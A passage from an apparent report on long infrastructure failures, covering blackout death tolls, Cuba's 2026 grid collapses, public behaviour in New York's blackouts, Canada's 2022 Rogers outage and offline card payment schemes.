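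After the storm, deaths became unusually concentrated in neighbourhoods that tended to have more large apartment buildings, more older residents and more households without cars. This is consistent with the blackout being responsible, since lifts and water pumps in tall buildings need electricity. However, Cowan and colleagues could not test this because they had no data on when each neighbourhood got its power back.

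No study has divided the deaths between the blackout and the storm's other effects. Lynn Goldman, one of the George Washington researchers, said more research was needed to learn how the hurricane was involved in each death. The loss of services probably caused most of the deaths, and nearly all of those services needed electricity. But some patients would have died even with the power on, because the roads to their hospitals were blocked.

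### Whether longer outages kill more people per head

New York's blackout of August 2003 is a better test of how many deaths an outage alone causes, because no storm came with it. The epidemiologists Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell estimated about 90 excess deaths in the city, mostly from disease. The table compares that outage with three others. The last column divides the deaths by the number of people who lost power.

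| Outage | Length | Deaths | Deaths per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain and Portugal, April 2025 | Up to about 16 hours | Fewer than 10, from news reports | Less than 0.02 |
| New York City, August 2003 | About a day | About 90 excess deaths | About 1 |
| Texas, February 2021 | Up to four days | At least 210, from official counts | About 5 |
| Puerto Rico, 2017–18 | Months | 2,975 excess deaths | About 90 |

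Deaths per person do rise with duration in this table, but the blackouts also differed in other ways. Texans were exposed to freezing weather, and some died of carbon monoxide poisoning while trying to keep warm, whereas Iberia's blackout happened on a mild spring day. The deaths were also counted in different ways. News reports of the Iberian blackout would have missed most deaths from chronic illness, as Puerto Rico's official count did, so the difference in death rates between Iberia and New York is probably smaller than the table shows.

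These four outages provide no evidence that the daily death toll rises as an outage goes on. Puerto Rico had 2,097 excess deaths by the end of December, or about 64 per 100,000 people. Dividing that by the average of 84 days without power gives about 0.8 per 100,000 for each day, slightly less than New York's figure for a single day. Excess deaths in Puerto Rico were also most frequent in the first two months.

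They do not rule it out either. The danger should grow once stocks of fuel, medicine and food run out, but in Puerto Rico ships and aircraft were refilling those stocks, and many of the most vulnerable people could leave.

### Cuba's fuel shortage

Cuba's electricity crisis began in mid-2024, according to CNN Chile's *Apagón masivo en Cuba* (2026), and became much worse when the island lost most of its imported oil. *Impact of the oil blockade on humanitarian needs* (2026), a briefing by the humanitarian analysis group ACAPS, estimates that Cuba needs about 100,000 barrels of oil a day and produces about 40% of that. In 2025 Venezuela supplied 61% of the imports and Mexico 25%. Venezuela has sent no oil since 3 January 2026, after the United States imprisoned its former president, Nicolás Maduro. Mexico suspended its shipments later that month.

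On 30 January President Trump threatened tariffs on goods from any country that supplied Cuba with oil. The United States has also kept tankers from reaching the island (Cullinan, *Health Should Never Be A Casualty Of Politics*, 2026). The US government says the blockade is meant to bring about political change and that food and medicine are exempt (The Straits Times, *WHO chief calls on US to lift oil blockade on Cuba*, 2026). At least one Russian tanker reached the island in the spring.

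The blockade is one of several causes of the outages. ACAPS notes that Cuba often cannot afford oil even when a seller is willing. Its power stations are also old. *Cuba Faces Increased Power Outages with Another Generator Out of Service* (Garcia, 2026) describes a plant in Santiago de Cuba that has run on Soviet-era technology since the mid-1960s. One of its units failed in October 2025, in October 2026 and again on 23 November.

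Satellite images provide a check on the official figures. ACAPS found that the light Cuba gave off at night fell by about a third between February and March 2026.

### Repeated collapses and repeated restarts

Sources give different counts of how many times Cuba's whole grid collapsed in 2026. ABC Color's *Más de la mitad de Cuba ya está conectada al sistema eléctrico* (2026), a report from the Spanish news agency EFE, counts the collapse of 18 September as the eighth. CBS News' *Cuba's power grid collapses again, leaving millions without electricity* (2026) counts "at least" six since January, which is consistent with EFE's count.

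The counts for the spring are harder to reconcile. ACAPS reports three national blackouts in March alone. But EFE, in ABC Color's *Cuba se recupera lentamente de un nuevo apagón nacional* (2026), called the collapse of 6 July the third of the year, so it counted only two before then. If ACAPS is right and EFE's later count is otherwise complete, the total by September was nine. The sources may differ on whether a blackout that spared a few areas counts as national.

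The dates from July onwards are clearer. The grid collapsed on 6, 10 and 14 July, according to Diario de Cuba's *Cuba sufre el tercer colapso de su sistema eléctrico en ocho días* (2026). It collapsed again late on 2 August. The next day, bad weather brought it down again while engineers were still restoring it, according to ABC Color's *Cuba sufre otro apagón nacional en menos de 24 horas* (2026). On 18 September, two high-voltage lines failed one after the other and the whole island lost power.

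Cuba's grid is so short of generation that it has little margin for further losses. On 18 September it had 1,113 MW available to meet an expected demand of 3,210 MW, according to Vasquez (2026), in *Cuba Faces Yet Another Total Blackout from National Electrical System*. Spain's grid collapsed after losing generation equal to about a tenth of demand. In Cuba, a tenth of the available generation was only about 110 MW, less than many single power station units produce. The Cuban operator had also already disconnected many of the customers that a grid normally cuts off in an emergency.

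Even so, the restarts worked, although each had to be a black start, made without outside power, because Cuba's grid has no links to other countries. The operator reconnected the whole country about two days after the collapse of 10 July (Torres, 2026, *Cuban National Power Grid Restored After Countrywide Blackout*). After the September collapse, it needed only about a day. But Marquez (2026) points out in *Electrical Grid Restored Across Cuba, Claims UNE* that a connected grid does not mean that homes have electricity. The operator had reconnected the lines but did not have enough power to send through them.

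On 12 August, when the grid was connected, Cubans could expect an average of two or three hours of electricity, according to ABC Color's *Cuba tendrá apagones este miércoles* (2026). The situation had not improved by late autumn. On 25 October, a line failure cut off two eastern provinces. The operator forecast 1,105 MW of supply against 2,800 MW of demand for the evening of 23 November, and Garcia reports similar shortfalls throughout the month. The blockade was still in force in late November.

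### Living with a few hours of electricity

Hospitals stayed open but did much less. ACAPS, citing the United Nations, reports that Cuban hospitals did not carry out nearly 96,400 planned operations between January and March, and that at least 46 blood banks lost operational capacity. Power cuts also stopped dialysis machines and ventilators and spoiled vaccines. In November Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the head of the World Health Organization (WHO), put the backlog at almost 100,000 operations, including 12,000 for children. That is so close to the March figure that it may not be a new count. If it is new, hospitals have kept the backlog from growing much since March.

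Other health figures are weaker evidence about the blackouts than they seem. Tedros said that life expectancy had fallen from 78.8 years in 2020 to 74.4 in 2025 and that infant mortality had more than doubled, to 9.9 deaths, presumably per 1,000 births (Cullinan's article gives the rate per 100,000). Both trends end before the blockade began. He also said that the survival rate for children with cancer had fallen from 85% to 65% since January. The same figures appear in Cuban state media, according to Siasat's *Cuba health crisis deepens under US energy blockade*. Doctors usually measure cancer survival over several years, so a fall of 20 percentage points within one year is hard to interpret.

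The number of deaths caused by Cuba's power cuts is unknown. Estimating it would require complete death records like those researchers used in Puerto Rico. Heavy emigration would again complicate the work, because Cuba's population has fallen by at least 18% since 2021.

Cuba's water supply depends on electricity and fuel. About 84% of the country's pumping equipment runs on electricity, and tanker trucks supply drinking water to nearly a million people, according to Global Issues' *Humanitarian pressures grow as Cuba continues to struggle with energy shortages* (2026). The fuel shortage also affects the trucks, so they cannot simply replace the pumps. Cooking has become harder too. The September collapse disrupted Havana's piped gas, according to 14ymedio's *Nuevo apagón total en Cuba por el colapso del sistema eléctrico* (2026). Cuban state media said 100,000 young children no longer received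 their daily litre of milk from the state.

Protests increased but did not threaten the government's control. ACAPS cites a count of about 115 protests in the first three months of 2026, 100 of them in March, the month of the first national collapses. In most of the protests, people banged pots in the street. The worst violence ACAPS describes was in the town of Morón, where demonstrators set fire to the local Communist Party office. The authorities responded with arrests and more police.

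Much of the state still works. The grid operator publishes a forecast of each day's cuts, repair crews go out and officials have negotiated with Washington. Solar parks delivered up to 715 MW at midday on 22 November, though they produce nothing for the evening peak. Even two or three hours of electricity are far better than none, because people can charge batteries and pumps can refill tanks. This may be why public order has not broken down after ten months of shortage.

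Cuba does not quite fit the definition of a bounded failure. Each collapse was bounded, but the underlying shortage continues, and engineers cannot end it without more fuel and working power stations. The shortage is still far below civilization scale, since it affects one country and the government remains in control.

### The longest outages and what ended them

Few failures of basic services have lasted for weeks. In Auckland, New Zealand's largest city, the four main cables supplying the business district failed in early 1998. Tigray, a region of northern Ethiopia, lost its telephone, internet and banking services for most of the war that began there in November 2020. The table compares these two failures with those in Puerto Rico and Cuba.

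| Failure | People affected | Duration | Services lost | Deaths | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auckland, 1998 | Workers and residents of the business district | About five weeks | Electricity, and the lifts and offices that needed it | None widely reported | An emergency overhead line |
| Puerto Rico, 2017–18 | About 3.3 million | An average of 84 days by the end of 2017, and longer for many | Electricity, water, telephones, medical care | About 3,000, including deaths from the storm itself | Crews, equipment and money from the mainland |
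| Tigray, 2020–22 | Most of the region's population | Most of the war | Telephones, internet, banking and, for long periods, electricity | Impossible to separate from deaths in the war | Reconnection after a peace agreement |
| Cuba, 2026 | More than 9 million | One to three days per collapse, with daily cuts all year | Electricity, and much of the water supply, medical care and transport | Unknown | Restarts ended each collapse, but the shortage continues |

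Technical difficulty explains only some of these durations. Auckland and Puerto Rico needed new lines, which took time to build. In Tigray, the fighting and the federal government's blockade kept repairs from starting, so services returned only after the two sides made peace. Cuba's engineers have shown they can restart the grid, but they cannot keep it fully supplied without foreign oil. In Tigray and Cuba, a political decision could have shortened the outage more than any engineering could.

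### Recovering without outside help

Each of these places needed different help from outside. The rest of New Zealand was still working, so Auckland businesses could move to other offices and contractors could bring in generators. Puerto Rico needed thousands of workers and equipment it did not make. Cuba needs fuel and spare parts. It also depends on humanitarian aid, which supports more than a million people, according to 14ymedio's *La ONU dice sostener un "apoyo cotidiano" en Cuba* (2026). In April the United Nations had raised $26.2 million for its response plan but was still about $68 million short, according to CiberCuba's *Crisis in Cuba* (2026).

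Restarting the grid is the one task for which Cuba did not need a neighbour with a working grid. This weakens the worry that Texas's isolated grid might not restart at all if it were short of fuel. But Cuba's peak demand is less than a twentieth of the Texas winter record, and a smaller grid is easier to restart. Cuban crews have also had more practice than most grid operators, who have never had to restart a whole country's grid. Castillo (2026), in *Cuba Faces Another Nationwide Power Outage as Energy System Crumbles*, counts ten national blackouts in roughly two years up to July.

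If every country lost power at once, a grid with intact equipment and its own fuel or hydropower could therefore probably restart. How much power it could then supply would depend on what the country produced for itself. Cuba pumps about 40% of the oil it needs, and on the September and November days described above its grid could meet between 35% and 39% of peak demand. These figures are close partly by chance, since broken power stations also limit supply, but they give a rough idea of how an oil-importing country might fare without trade. Its supply would shrink further as machines wore out and it couldn't import parts.

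A country with a wrecked grid and no outside help would be worse off than Puerto Rico was. Without the mainland, Puerto Rico would have had to rebuild its lines from the poles, cables and transformers it had in store, and nearly a quarter of a million people could not have left for the mainland. Even with that help, the risk of dying was 22% above normal for six months. About 3,000 people died, and the same storm with no outside help would have killed at least that many.

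## New York in 1965, 1977 and 2003: how people behave in a blackout

New York City lost nearly all its electricity in November 1965, July 1977 and August 2003. In 1965 and 2003 the police made fewer arrests than usual, while volunteers directed traffic and neighbours helped one another. In 1977 people looted shops and started hundreds of fires. Public behaviour affects how a blackout ends, because repair crews need safe streets and cooperation can partly make up for lost services. Sociologists have found that people usually cooperate in disasters, but most of their evidence comes from short emergencies in which help soon arrived from outside.

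### The three blackouts

The 1965 blackout began at a hydroelectric plant in Ontario and spread, cutting power to about 30 million people. New York went dark at 5:28 p.m., and its last district got power back just before seven the next morning (Federal Power Commission, 1965). According to a newspaper headline reproduced in Smithsonian Magazine, 800,000 people were caught in the subway.

Time's *The Northeast* describes volunteers directing traffic at unlit junctions across the region, and men and youths guarding neighbourhood shops on their own initiative. American Heritage's *1965 Twenty-five Years Ago* (1990) counts 96 arrests in New York, a quarter of the normal number according to Time. Two people died, one after falling on a staircase and the other of a heart attack after climbing ten floors.

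In 1977 lightning struck transmission lines during a heat wave, and by 9:36 p.m. the whole city was dark. *Impact Assessment of the 1977 New York City Blackout* (Corwin and Miles, 1978), a study for the US Department of Energy, records 1,809 incidents of looting and vandalism. Firefighters dealt with 1,037 fires, about three times the normal daily number. But some districts had a holiday mood, and people on upper floors fetched water from neighbours lower down.

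Corwin and Miles count 3,076 arrests for looting, while the Congressional Research Service's *The Cost of an Urban Blackout* (1978) gives 3,776 arrests. The difference of 700 is close to the city's usual 647 arrests a day, so the higher figure probably includes arrests unrelated to the blackout. Arrests also depend on police tactics. A police official quoted in *Arrests in Blackout Dwarf 60s Riots* (1977) said officers had moved in on looters, whereas in the 1960s riots, especially in 1968, they had tried to seal off the area. Fires and damaged shops are therefore better measures of the disorder.

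Officials linked two deaths to the 1977 blackout, but total deaths in the city rose from 176 on 13 July to 234 the next day. Heart, circulatory and kidney disease accounted for most of the increase. Heat may explain part of the rise, since daily deaths reached 298 in the even hotter week that followed, when the power was on.

The 2003 blackout began shortly after 4 p.m. KPBS (2013) reports at least six deaths, some looting and fewer arrests than at the same time in 2002. Fire was a greater danger than crime. BBC's *Whether rich or poor, it was the longest of nights* (2025) reports that crews attended more than 60 fires in homes that night, and that two people died in fires started by people trying to provide light in their homes. Brooklyn alone had 25 serious fires in 24 hours, more than the whole city normally has.

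| | 1965 | 1977 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People affected | About 30 million in the US and Canada | 8–9 million in the city and Westchester County | About 50 million in the US and Canada |
| Duration in the city | Up to 13.5 hours | Up to 25 hours | About a day |
| Main services lost | Subways, lifts, traffic signals | Subways, lifts, fuel pumps, sewage treatment | Subways, lifts, traffic signals |
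| Arrests in the city | 96 | About 3,100 for looting | About 100 fewer than usual |
| Fires in the city | 241 | 1,037, of which 60 were major | More than 60 in homes |
| Deaths | 2 | 2 in the official count | At least 6 in press counts, about 90 excess deaths |
| What ended it | A plant that had kept running and power from upstate | Reconnection to neighbouring grids | Power from neighbouring areas |

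The fire figures for 2003 cover only homes, so they are not comparable with the totals for the other two years.

### Why 1977 brought looting

Only the 1977 blackout began after most shops had closed. In 1965 and 2003, owners and staff were still there to lock up or stand guard. Neither darkness nor heat alone explains the 1977 looting, because the sun had already set when the power failed in November 1965, and August 2003 was also hot.

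The late hour also can't explain why some districts suffered far more than others that went dark at the same time. The Congressional Research Service estimated from applications for emergency aid that 55% of the damage was in Brooklyn and 25% in the Bronx. Westchester County, a mostly suburban area north of the city, lost power in the same blackout and had only 43 looted shops and 20 arrests. It was less crowded than the city, though, and got its power back by early morning.

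The economy seems to explain these differences. Baruch College's *Blackouts Night of Terror* describes New York in 1977 as close to default and cutting services as unemployment rose. WGBH's *When the Lights Went Out in New York* (2015) distinguishes a first wave of thieves, who took cars and television sets, from a second wave of ordinary poor residents. According to The New York Sun's *Sea Change*, an editorial on the 2003 blackout, many Bronx owners burned their own buildings in 1977 because insurance would pay them more than a buyer. That incentive had largely gone by 2003.

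Court records complicate this explanation. Of the people charged after the blackout, 45% had jobs, compared with 30% of a sample of defendants from the previous five weeks. Corwin and Miles did not find the difference statistically significant, but nothing in these figures suggests that the looters were poorer than the people the police usually arrested. They may still have been poorer than other New Yorkers, since four in ten of those charged were on welfare or otherwise unemployed.

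There is less evidence that people looted because they had lost trust in the authorities. The sociologist David Riesman told Time that people had behaved well in 1965 because they blamed fate for the blackout. In 1977 the mayor accused the power company of gross negligence, but only after the looting had started. New York had also had a serious riot in 1964, so good relations with the police are unlikely to explain the calm in 1965.

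The speed and location of the police response probably mattered more. In 1977 the police first sent large forces to guard Manhattan's expensive shopping streets and left many local shops with little or no protection. In 2003 they quickly sent large numbers of officers across the city, particularly to high-crime areas, according to *When Lights Went Out*, a review of policing in four places. Police Magazine reports that most public safety officials also credited the experience of the September 2001 attacks, which had prepared the public and the emergency services. Those officials were judging their own work, and nobody knows what would have happened with fewer police.

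Three blackouts are too few to separate these causes. Most likely, the late hour made looting easy, poverty influenced where it broke out, and the slow police response let it spread.

### What disaster sociology adds

Systematic research on disaster behaviour began in the United States around 1950. Charles Fritz led a University of Chicago team that interviewed survivors of tornadoes, explosions and other disasters. In 1963 Enrico Quarantelli and Russell Dynes helped found the Disaster Research Center at Ohio State University. It sent small teams to disaster areas, often within days, to interview residents and officials and collect documents.

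Researchers found that panic was rare. Quarantelli defined panic as flight in which people stop considering others, and argued that it occurs when people believe they are trapped and their last way out is closing. A blackout seldom creates that situation outside a crowded tunnel or a burning building.

They also found that strangers often form new groups to do jobs nobody assigned them. Dynes called these "emergent groups", and the volunteers who directed traffic in 1965 are an example. People also improvise with whatever equipment they have. In 1977 a New York nursing home asked for a police car so it could start its generator from the car's battery.

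Corwin and Miles summarize Dynes and Quarantelli's distinction between two kinds of looting. After natural disasters, the few people who loot usually act alone and in secret, and many come from outside the area. Residents may take food or medical supplies, but their neighbours don't regard this as theft. In civil disturbances, local people loot openly, in groups or even as families, and they choose particular targets, such as furniture and liquor shops. Corwin and Miles put the 1977 looting in the second category.

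That classification preserves the finding that looting is rare in disasters, but it does little to predict how people will behave in the next blackout, because nobody could have known at 9:30 p.m. on 13 July 1977 which kind of event was about to begin. The interviews are also weaker evidence because people who helped are more willing to describe what they did than people who stole.

Quarantelli studied an exception on the Caribbean island of St Croix, where looting became widespread after Hurricane Hugo in 1989. He attributed the looting to the scale of the destruction, the island's isolation, sharp inequality and an ineffective police force. These conditions would be more common in a civilization-scale failure than in the short American disasters that make up most of the research.

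Officials can also do harm by expecting disorder that does not happen. Kathleen Tierney and colleagues studied the news coverage and official response after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, and argued that exaggerated reports of violence had encouraged the authorities to treat survivors as a threat. New Orleans moved police from search and rescue to stopping looters while people were still stranded. The sociologists Lee Clarke and Caron Chess call this kind of reaction "elite panic".

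During the 1965 blackout, a radio station in Rochester, New York, broadcast unverified reports of mass looting in Black neighbourhoods, and squads of police rushed there to find only a few broken windows. The same mistake would do more harm in a long blackout, when police might be needed to escort fuel deliveries or rescue people. But the fear of looting was justified in 1977, and the large police deployment in 2003 did no obvious harm. Officials should check reports before moving people away from rescue work.

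### A short blackout in Iberia and a longer one in Maracaibo

The Iberian blackout of 2025 fits the pattern of 1965 and 2003. News reports described calm streets, volunteers directing traffic and people gathering around battery radios. Such reports can't show how common this behaviour was, and the conditions favoured calm. The blackout began in the middle of a working day, and *Blackout in Spain*, a study of the emergency medical services, notes that 55% of the country's supply was back by 22:55. Much of Spain therefore spent only an hour or two of the night without power.

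Maracaibo, Venezuela's second-largest city, went through a much harsher blackout in March 2019. A failure on the national grid cut power to most of the country for several days, which also cut off much of the water supply, telephone service and card payments. Doctors reported hospital deaths, which the government disputed. After about three days, crowds in Maracaibo began looting, and they emptied hundreds of shops and warehouses before the authorities regained control. Power returned as engineers restored transmission from the country's main hydroelectric dam.

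Maracaibo's residents had already lived through years of shortages and power cuts. Hyperinflation had made banknotes scarce, so many people could not buy food once card terminals stopped working, even if they had money in the bank. No one can tell how much of the looting came from the length of the blackout and how much from the poverty that preceded it.

Public order has held in Cuba through much longer power cuts in 2026, so long outages in poor countries do not always end in looting. But Cubans usually had a few hours of electricity a day, whereas Maracaibo lost nearly everything at once and its police were slow to respond.

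### What cooperation can and cannot replace

Neighbours can make up for a good deal of what a city loses in its first day without power by checking on older people, sharing food before it spoils, giving lifts and carrying water upstairs. This also relieves the emergency services. New Yorkers made 70,680 emergency calls during the 1977 blackout, nearly four times the usual number, but the police estimated that only 10–20% needed a patrol car. Many callers wanted information or help getting out of a building.

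Much of this help depended on services that were still working. New York's water flows from its reservoirs mostly by gravity and reaches the fifth or sixth floor without pumps. Most apartment buildings also had roof tanks that held enough for 24 to 48 hours. People on high floors could therefore get water from neighbours who still had some. In a city that relies on electric pumps, the neighbours' taps would soon run dry too, and volunteers could not treat and deliver enough water for millions of people.

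Telephones kept working in 1977 because the exchanges had emergency power. New Yorkers made 80 million calls on the first full day, compared with 36 million normally. In a blackout today, most British mobile masts would lose power within an hour or so, which would make it much harder for people to find out who needed help. Fuel also limits how long people can share transport. The number of taxis in New York fell as the blackout went on, because most petrol pumps needed electricity.

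Medical care came under strain sooner. About 1,100 people in the power company's area depended on life-support equipment at home. Neighbours could carry them downstairs but could not run a respirator without power. The blackout lasted up to 25 hours, and most of the hospitals surveyed had emergency power for at least 24. Some hospitals ran short of batteries and sterile supplies, partly because the only people with keys to the storerooms could not get to work. Corwin and Miles judged that these shortages could have become critical in a longer blackout.

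New York's blackouts never showed how long cooperation would last. By 1 p.m. on the day after the 2003 blackout began, the only request for federal help had been for one generator, according to Fox News' *Cities Climb Back From Blackout of 2003*.

Volunteers cannot repair the grid. In 1965 the power company lost 1,500 MW of generating capacity because the equipment meant to protect its machines during shutdown had no power. The main bearing of its largest generator burned out when the oil pump stopped. The company could still restore electricity to the city because one of its plants had kept running and power was available from upstate. Without a working grid within reach or a factory able to supply parts, cooperation could have kept more New Yorkers alive, but it could not have ended the blackout.

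## Canada's Rogers outage of 2022: what happens when electronic payments stop

On 8 July 2022 Rogers Communications, one of Canada's largest telecommunications companies, lost its mobile, internet and home telephone networks for about 26 hours. The outage affected more than 12 million customers, many of whom could not reach 911, the emergency number. Debit cards stopped working across the country, even for people who were not Rogers customers. Because the electricity stayed on, the outage shows the effects of losing communications and payments more clearly than any blackout does. Payments matter because most people buy their food. If a long payment failure could leave people hungry even when warehouses are full, a software fault could cause mass deaths without damaging any equipment.

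### How Rogers lost its network and got it back

Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), an independent review for the Canadian regulator, traces the outage to an upgrade of the core network, which carried both mobile and fixed-line traffic. Rogers staff deleted a filter that limited how much routing information reached the core routers. The routers had no overload protection, and the excess information crashed them within minutes.

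Rogers had first rated the seven-phase upgrade as high-risk. After the earlier phases went well, a risk-scoring algorithm re-rated the sixth phase as low-risk, so staff did not have to test the change in a laboratory or get senior approval. But the earlier successes were weak evidence that removing a filter in the sixth phase would be safe.

The failure also made repairs harder. Engineers normally diagnosed faults through a management network, but that network ran over the core that had just crashed, so Rogers had to send people to the equipment. Many of its staff had only Rogers phones and could not talk to one another until the company sent them SIM cards from rival networks. Engineers could not see the routers' error logs at first, and Rogers had made several changes that night, any of which might have caused the crash. Finding the cause took about 14 hours. Engineers then restored service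 region by region, limiting how fast phones could reconnect to avoid overloading the network again.

The repair was slow, but it never stalled as it would in a civilization-scale failure, because Rogers staff could still drive to the sites and use other companies' networks.

Many 911 calls failed because the Rogers masts were still transmitting, so most phones stayed connected to them instead of switching to a rival network. Some calls got through on older 2G and 3G equipment, and some newer phones switched networks automatically. Rogers took almost four hours to notify the companies that run the 911 network. *Hamilton man unable to call 911 during Rogers outage* (2022) reports that a woman in her 70s collapsed while her brother searched the street for a working phone. She died, but doctors said her aneurysm would probably have been fatal anyway. Hospitals stayed open, although some cancer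 patients had to reschedule appointments, according to SiliconANGLE (2022).

The payment failure came through Interac, the company that runs Canada's debit card network and a popular service for sending money between bank accounts. According to Interac (2023), it normally handles nearly 25 million transactions on such a day. The failure of the Rogers core also disabled Interac's backup circuits. Interac fixed this common-mode weakness by adding a second telecommunications company, completing the work in June 2023. Royal Bank of Canada also reported problems with cash machines and online banking, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Banks, payments hit as Rogers suffers major network failure in Canada*. The local news site ngtimes.ca reported that shoppers could still use cash and credit cards.

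### How a card payment works and where it fails

An ordinary card payment needs an answer from the customer's bank while the customer waits:

1. The shop's terminal reads the card, and the customer enters a PIN if the purchase requires one.
2. The terminal sends a request to the acquirer, the company that handles card payments for the shop.
3. The acquirer passes the request through a card network, such as Visa or Interac, to the issuer, which is the bank that supplied the card.
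4. The issuer checks the balance and the risk of fraud, then sends an approval or refusal back along the same route.
5. The banks settle the money between themselves later, usually the next day in Spain.

The table shows how this process and its alternatives cope with three kinds of failure.

| What fails | Ordinary card payment | Offline card payment | Cash machine | Cash in hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
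| Electricity at the shop | Works while the terminal, till and connection have backup power | Works while the terminal and till have backup power | Most stop within 20 minutes | Works if the shop stays open |
| Telecommunications | Fails | Works up to a limit | Fails | Works |
| The customer's bank | Fails, unless the card network approves the payment on the bank's behalf | Uncertain, because the system is designed for lost connections | Usually fails for that bank's customers | Works |

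The card terminal is rarely the weakest part of the payment system in a power cut. *The impact of the 28 April 2025 blackout on Spain's payment systems* (Cremades, Esandi and Pérez, 2025) reports that a terminal's battery typically lasts about 24 hours in average use. Fewer than 4% of Spanish cash machines have an alternative power source, and even those need a working network connection.

### Paying offline, and who bears the loss

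In an offline payment, the customer inserts the card and enters the PIN, and the terminal checks that the card is genuine and the PIN is correct. The card's chip, instead of the customer's bank, then approves the purchase if it falls within limits the bank has set. The terminal stores the transaction, and the Riksbank's *Offline payments* explains that the shop sends it to the acquirer once the connection returns. The acquirer, which handles the shop's card payments, pays the shop. The customer's bank pays the acquirer and deducts the money from the customer's account.

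Nobody can check the balance during an offline card payment, so customers can spend money they do not have. Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, agreed with banks, card networks and retailers on how to handle this risk. Its memo *Increased possibilities to make offline card payments in Sweden* (2025) sets two limits, one of which applies to each purchase. The card issuer bears the risk up to at least 2,000 Swedish kronor (SEK), or roughly €200. If a customer with SEK 300 in the bank buys SEK 800 of food, the shop still receives SEK 800, and the bank has to recover the missing SEK 500 from the customer. For purchases above the limit, the shop has no such guarantee.

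The second limit caps the total a card can spend offline and must be high enough to cover at least a week of a household's essential purchases. The running total returns to zero when the card next makes an online payment. The limit caps the bank's loss on each card, but the card eventually stops working if the connection stays down. Shops need to store only seven days of transactions. Offline cards therefore provide about a week of backup. The scheme also excludes customers who cannot have an overdraft, most of whom are under 18.

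### What happened to spending in the Iberian blackout

The blackout of April 2025 let researchers measure a sudden loss of electronic payments. Cremades and colleagues found that card payments in Spain between noon and midnight were €340 million, 55% less than the €757 million on a similar Monday three weeks earlier. Payments through Bizum, a mobile service, fell by 75%. BBVA Research's *El apagón en tiempo real* (2025) found that card spending by the bank's customers in the affected areas fell by less, 41 percentage points, probably in part because its figure includes the morning. CaixaBank Research's *Spain's catering sector kicks off the year on a good footing* (2025) estimates that total household consumption fell by 34% and restaurant spending by up to 57%.

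Card payments for food fell somewhat less. According to the central bank's figures, payments fell 35% at large retailers and food shops and 63% at supermarkets, which are counted separately, or about 40% for the two categories together.

But these falls reflect the loss of electricity more than the loss of payment systems. At the worst moments, small shops took more than 80% fewer payments than normal, largely because many had closed without power for their tills, scales and computers. Large shops were more likely to have generators, and some could take cards offline. In the early afternoon they handled almost as many payments as usual. The main systems that settle payments between banks also kept running.

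Cash helped those who already had it. *Keep calm and carry cash* (Faella and Zamora-Pérez, 2025) cites a survey in which 39% of Spaniards said they kept some at home as a precaution. Many people without cash could not get any, and Cremades and colleagues found that withdrawals fell by 34% on the day. González Constán (2026) notes in *How do we pay when the power goes out?* that some of the cash machines still working ran out of banknotes.

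People also withdrew more cash in places that still had electricity. In the Balearic and Canary Islands and Spain's two North African cities, BBVA's customers took out 67% more than normal. Withdrawals across Spain were more than double their usual level on each of the next two days. Banks could meet this demand because the power was back and the central bank had plenty of notes. In a longer or wider failure, the same rush could empty cash machines in places the failure had not reached.

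### What governments have done since

Sweden has gone furthest, partly because Swedes use so little cash. Offline card payments became available on 1 July 2026 for food, medicine and fuel at staffed petrol stations, according to the Riksbank's *Offline card payments* (2026). The scheme covers most adults' cards from seven issuers and is meant to work during disruptions of up to seven days. The Riksbank is also studying an offline version of Swish, the country's main mobile payment service.

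On the same day, a law took effect that requires food shops and chemists to accept cash at staffed checkouts, with some exceptions (Riksdag's *The possibility to use cash to be improved*). The Riksbank advises households to keep about SEK 1,000 in cash per adult and cards from more than one network (*Payments Report 2026*).

Iceland's central bank approved a similar scheme for essential goods, with a limit of 50,000 krónur per card, also from 1 July 2026 (RegAlert, 2026). Norway strengthened customers' right to pay in cash in shops in October 2024. A Riksbank text from March 2025, republished in nocash.ro's *Sweden's Riksbank works on offline payments in contingency planning for war outbreak* (2025), says Norway and Denmark already had offline card payments or would soon have them.

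Measures in the euro area differ by country. Faella and Zamora-Pérez report that authorities in Finland, Austria and the Netherlands suggest keeping about €70 to €100 in cash per household member, or enough for 72 hours of essentials. In 2025 Finland was exploring cash machines that could keep working through digital failures. Estonia has made progress on offline cards, and Spain's central bank is coordinating talks on using them more widely. The planned digital euro would include offline payments, but in spring 2026 the European Union had not decided whether to adopt it.

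### One town's food and cash

The Swedish advice makes it possible to estimate how long a town could buy food with the cash in its homes. The Riksbank based its SEK 1,000 on official figures for typical food consumption, according to Capital Business' *Sweden's central bank urges households to keep cash reserves amid global uncertainty* (2026). The sum should cover an adult's basic expenses for a week (fakti.bg's *Sweden to oblige supermarkets and pharmacies to accept cash payments*). An imaginary town with 10,000 adults therefore needs:

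10,000 × SEK 1,000 = SEK 10 million a week

Just over 40% of Swedish households already have that much cash per adult. Suppose they hold exactly SEK 1,000 per adult, the other households hold nothing, and all households are the same size:

10,000 × 0.4 × SEK 1,000 = SEK 4 million

That would buy the whole town's food for 2.8 days. If nobody shared, 4,000 adults could shop for a week and the other 6,000 could buy nothing from the first day. The real total would be higher, because some households keep more than SEK 1,000 and some of those counted here as having no cash keep smaller sums.

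The same notes could also pay for food more than once. To cover the full SEK 10 million, each note would have to be spent in the shops two and a half times that week on average, so the shops would have to pay the notes out again, for example as wages, instead of locking them in a safe. Normally banks put notes back into circulation by collecting the shops' takings and refilling cash machines.

Offline cards make a bigger difference. If they covered exactly one week of food for every adult, they would add SEK 10 million, and everyone could shop for the first week as long as the shops had power. In the second week, only the 40% with cash could still shop.

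### Could lost payments alone stop the supply of food?

When Maracaibo lost card payments in 2019, it had also lost electricity. If only electronic payments failed, the food, lorries and workers would still be there. People would lose their usual way of recording who owes what, but they can replace it with much simpler tools.

Supermarkets already buy their stock on credit. European Union law generally gives large buyers up to 30 days to pay smaller suppliers of perishable food, so a supermarket could keep receiving deliveries for weeks before payment was due. Credit for shoppers is harder to arrange, but Ireland managed it in 1970, when a strike closed the main banks for about six months. People kept paying with cheques that nobody could clear until the banks reopened. The economist Antoin Murphy attributed this partly to shopkeepers and publicans, who knew their customers well enough to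 judge whose cheques were good. Cashiers in a modern city don't know their customers that well, and most customers no longer have a chequebook. A government could make shops more willing to give credit by guaranteeing shoppers' debts, much as Swedish banks now do for offline purchases.

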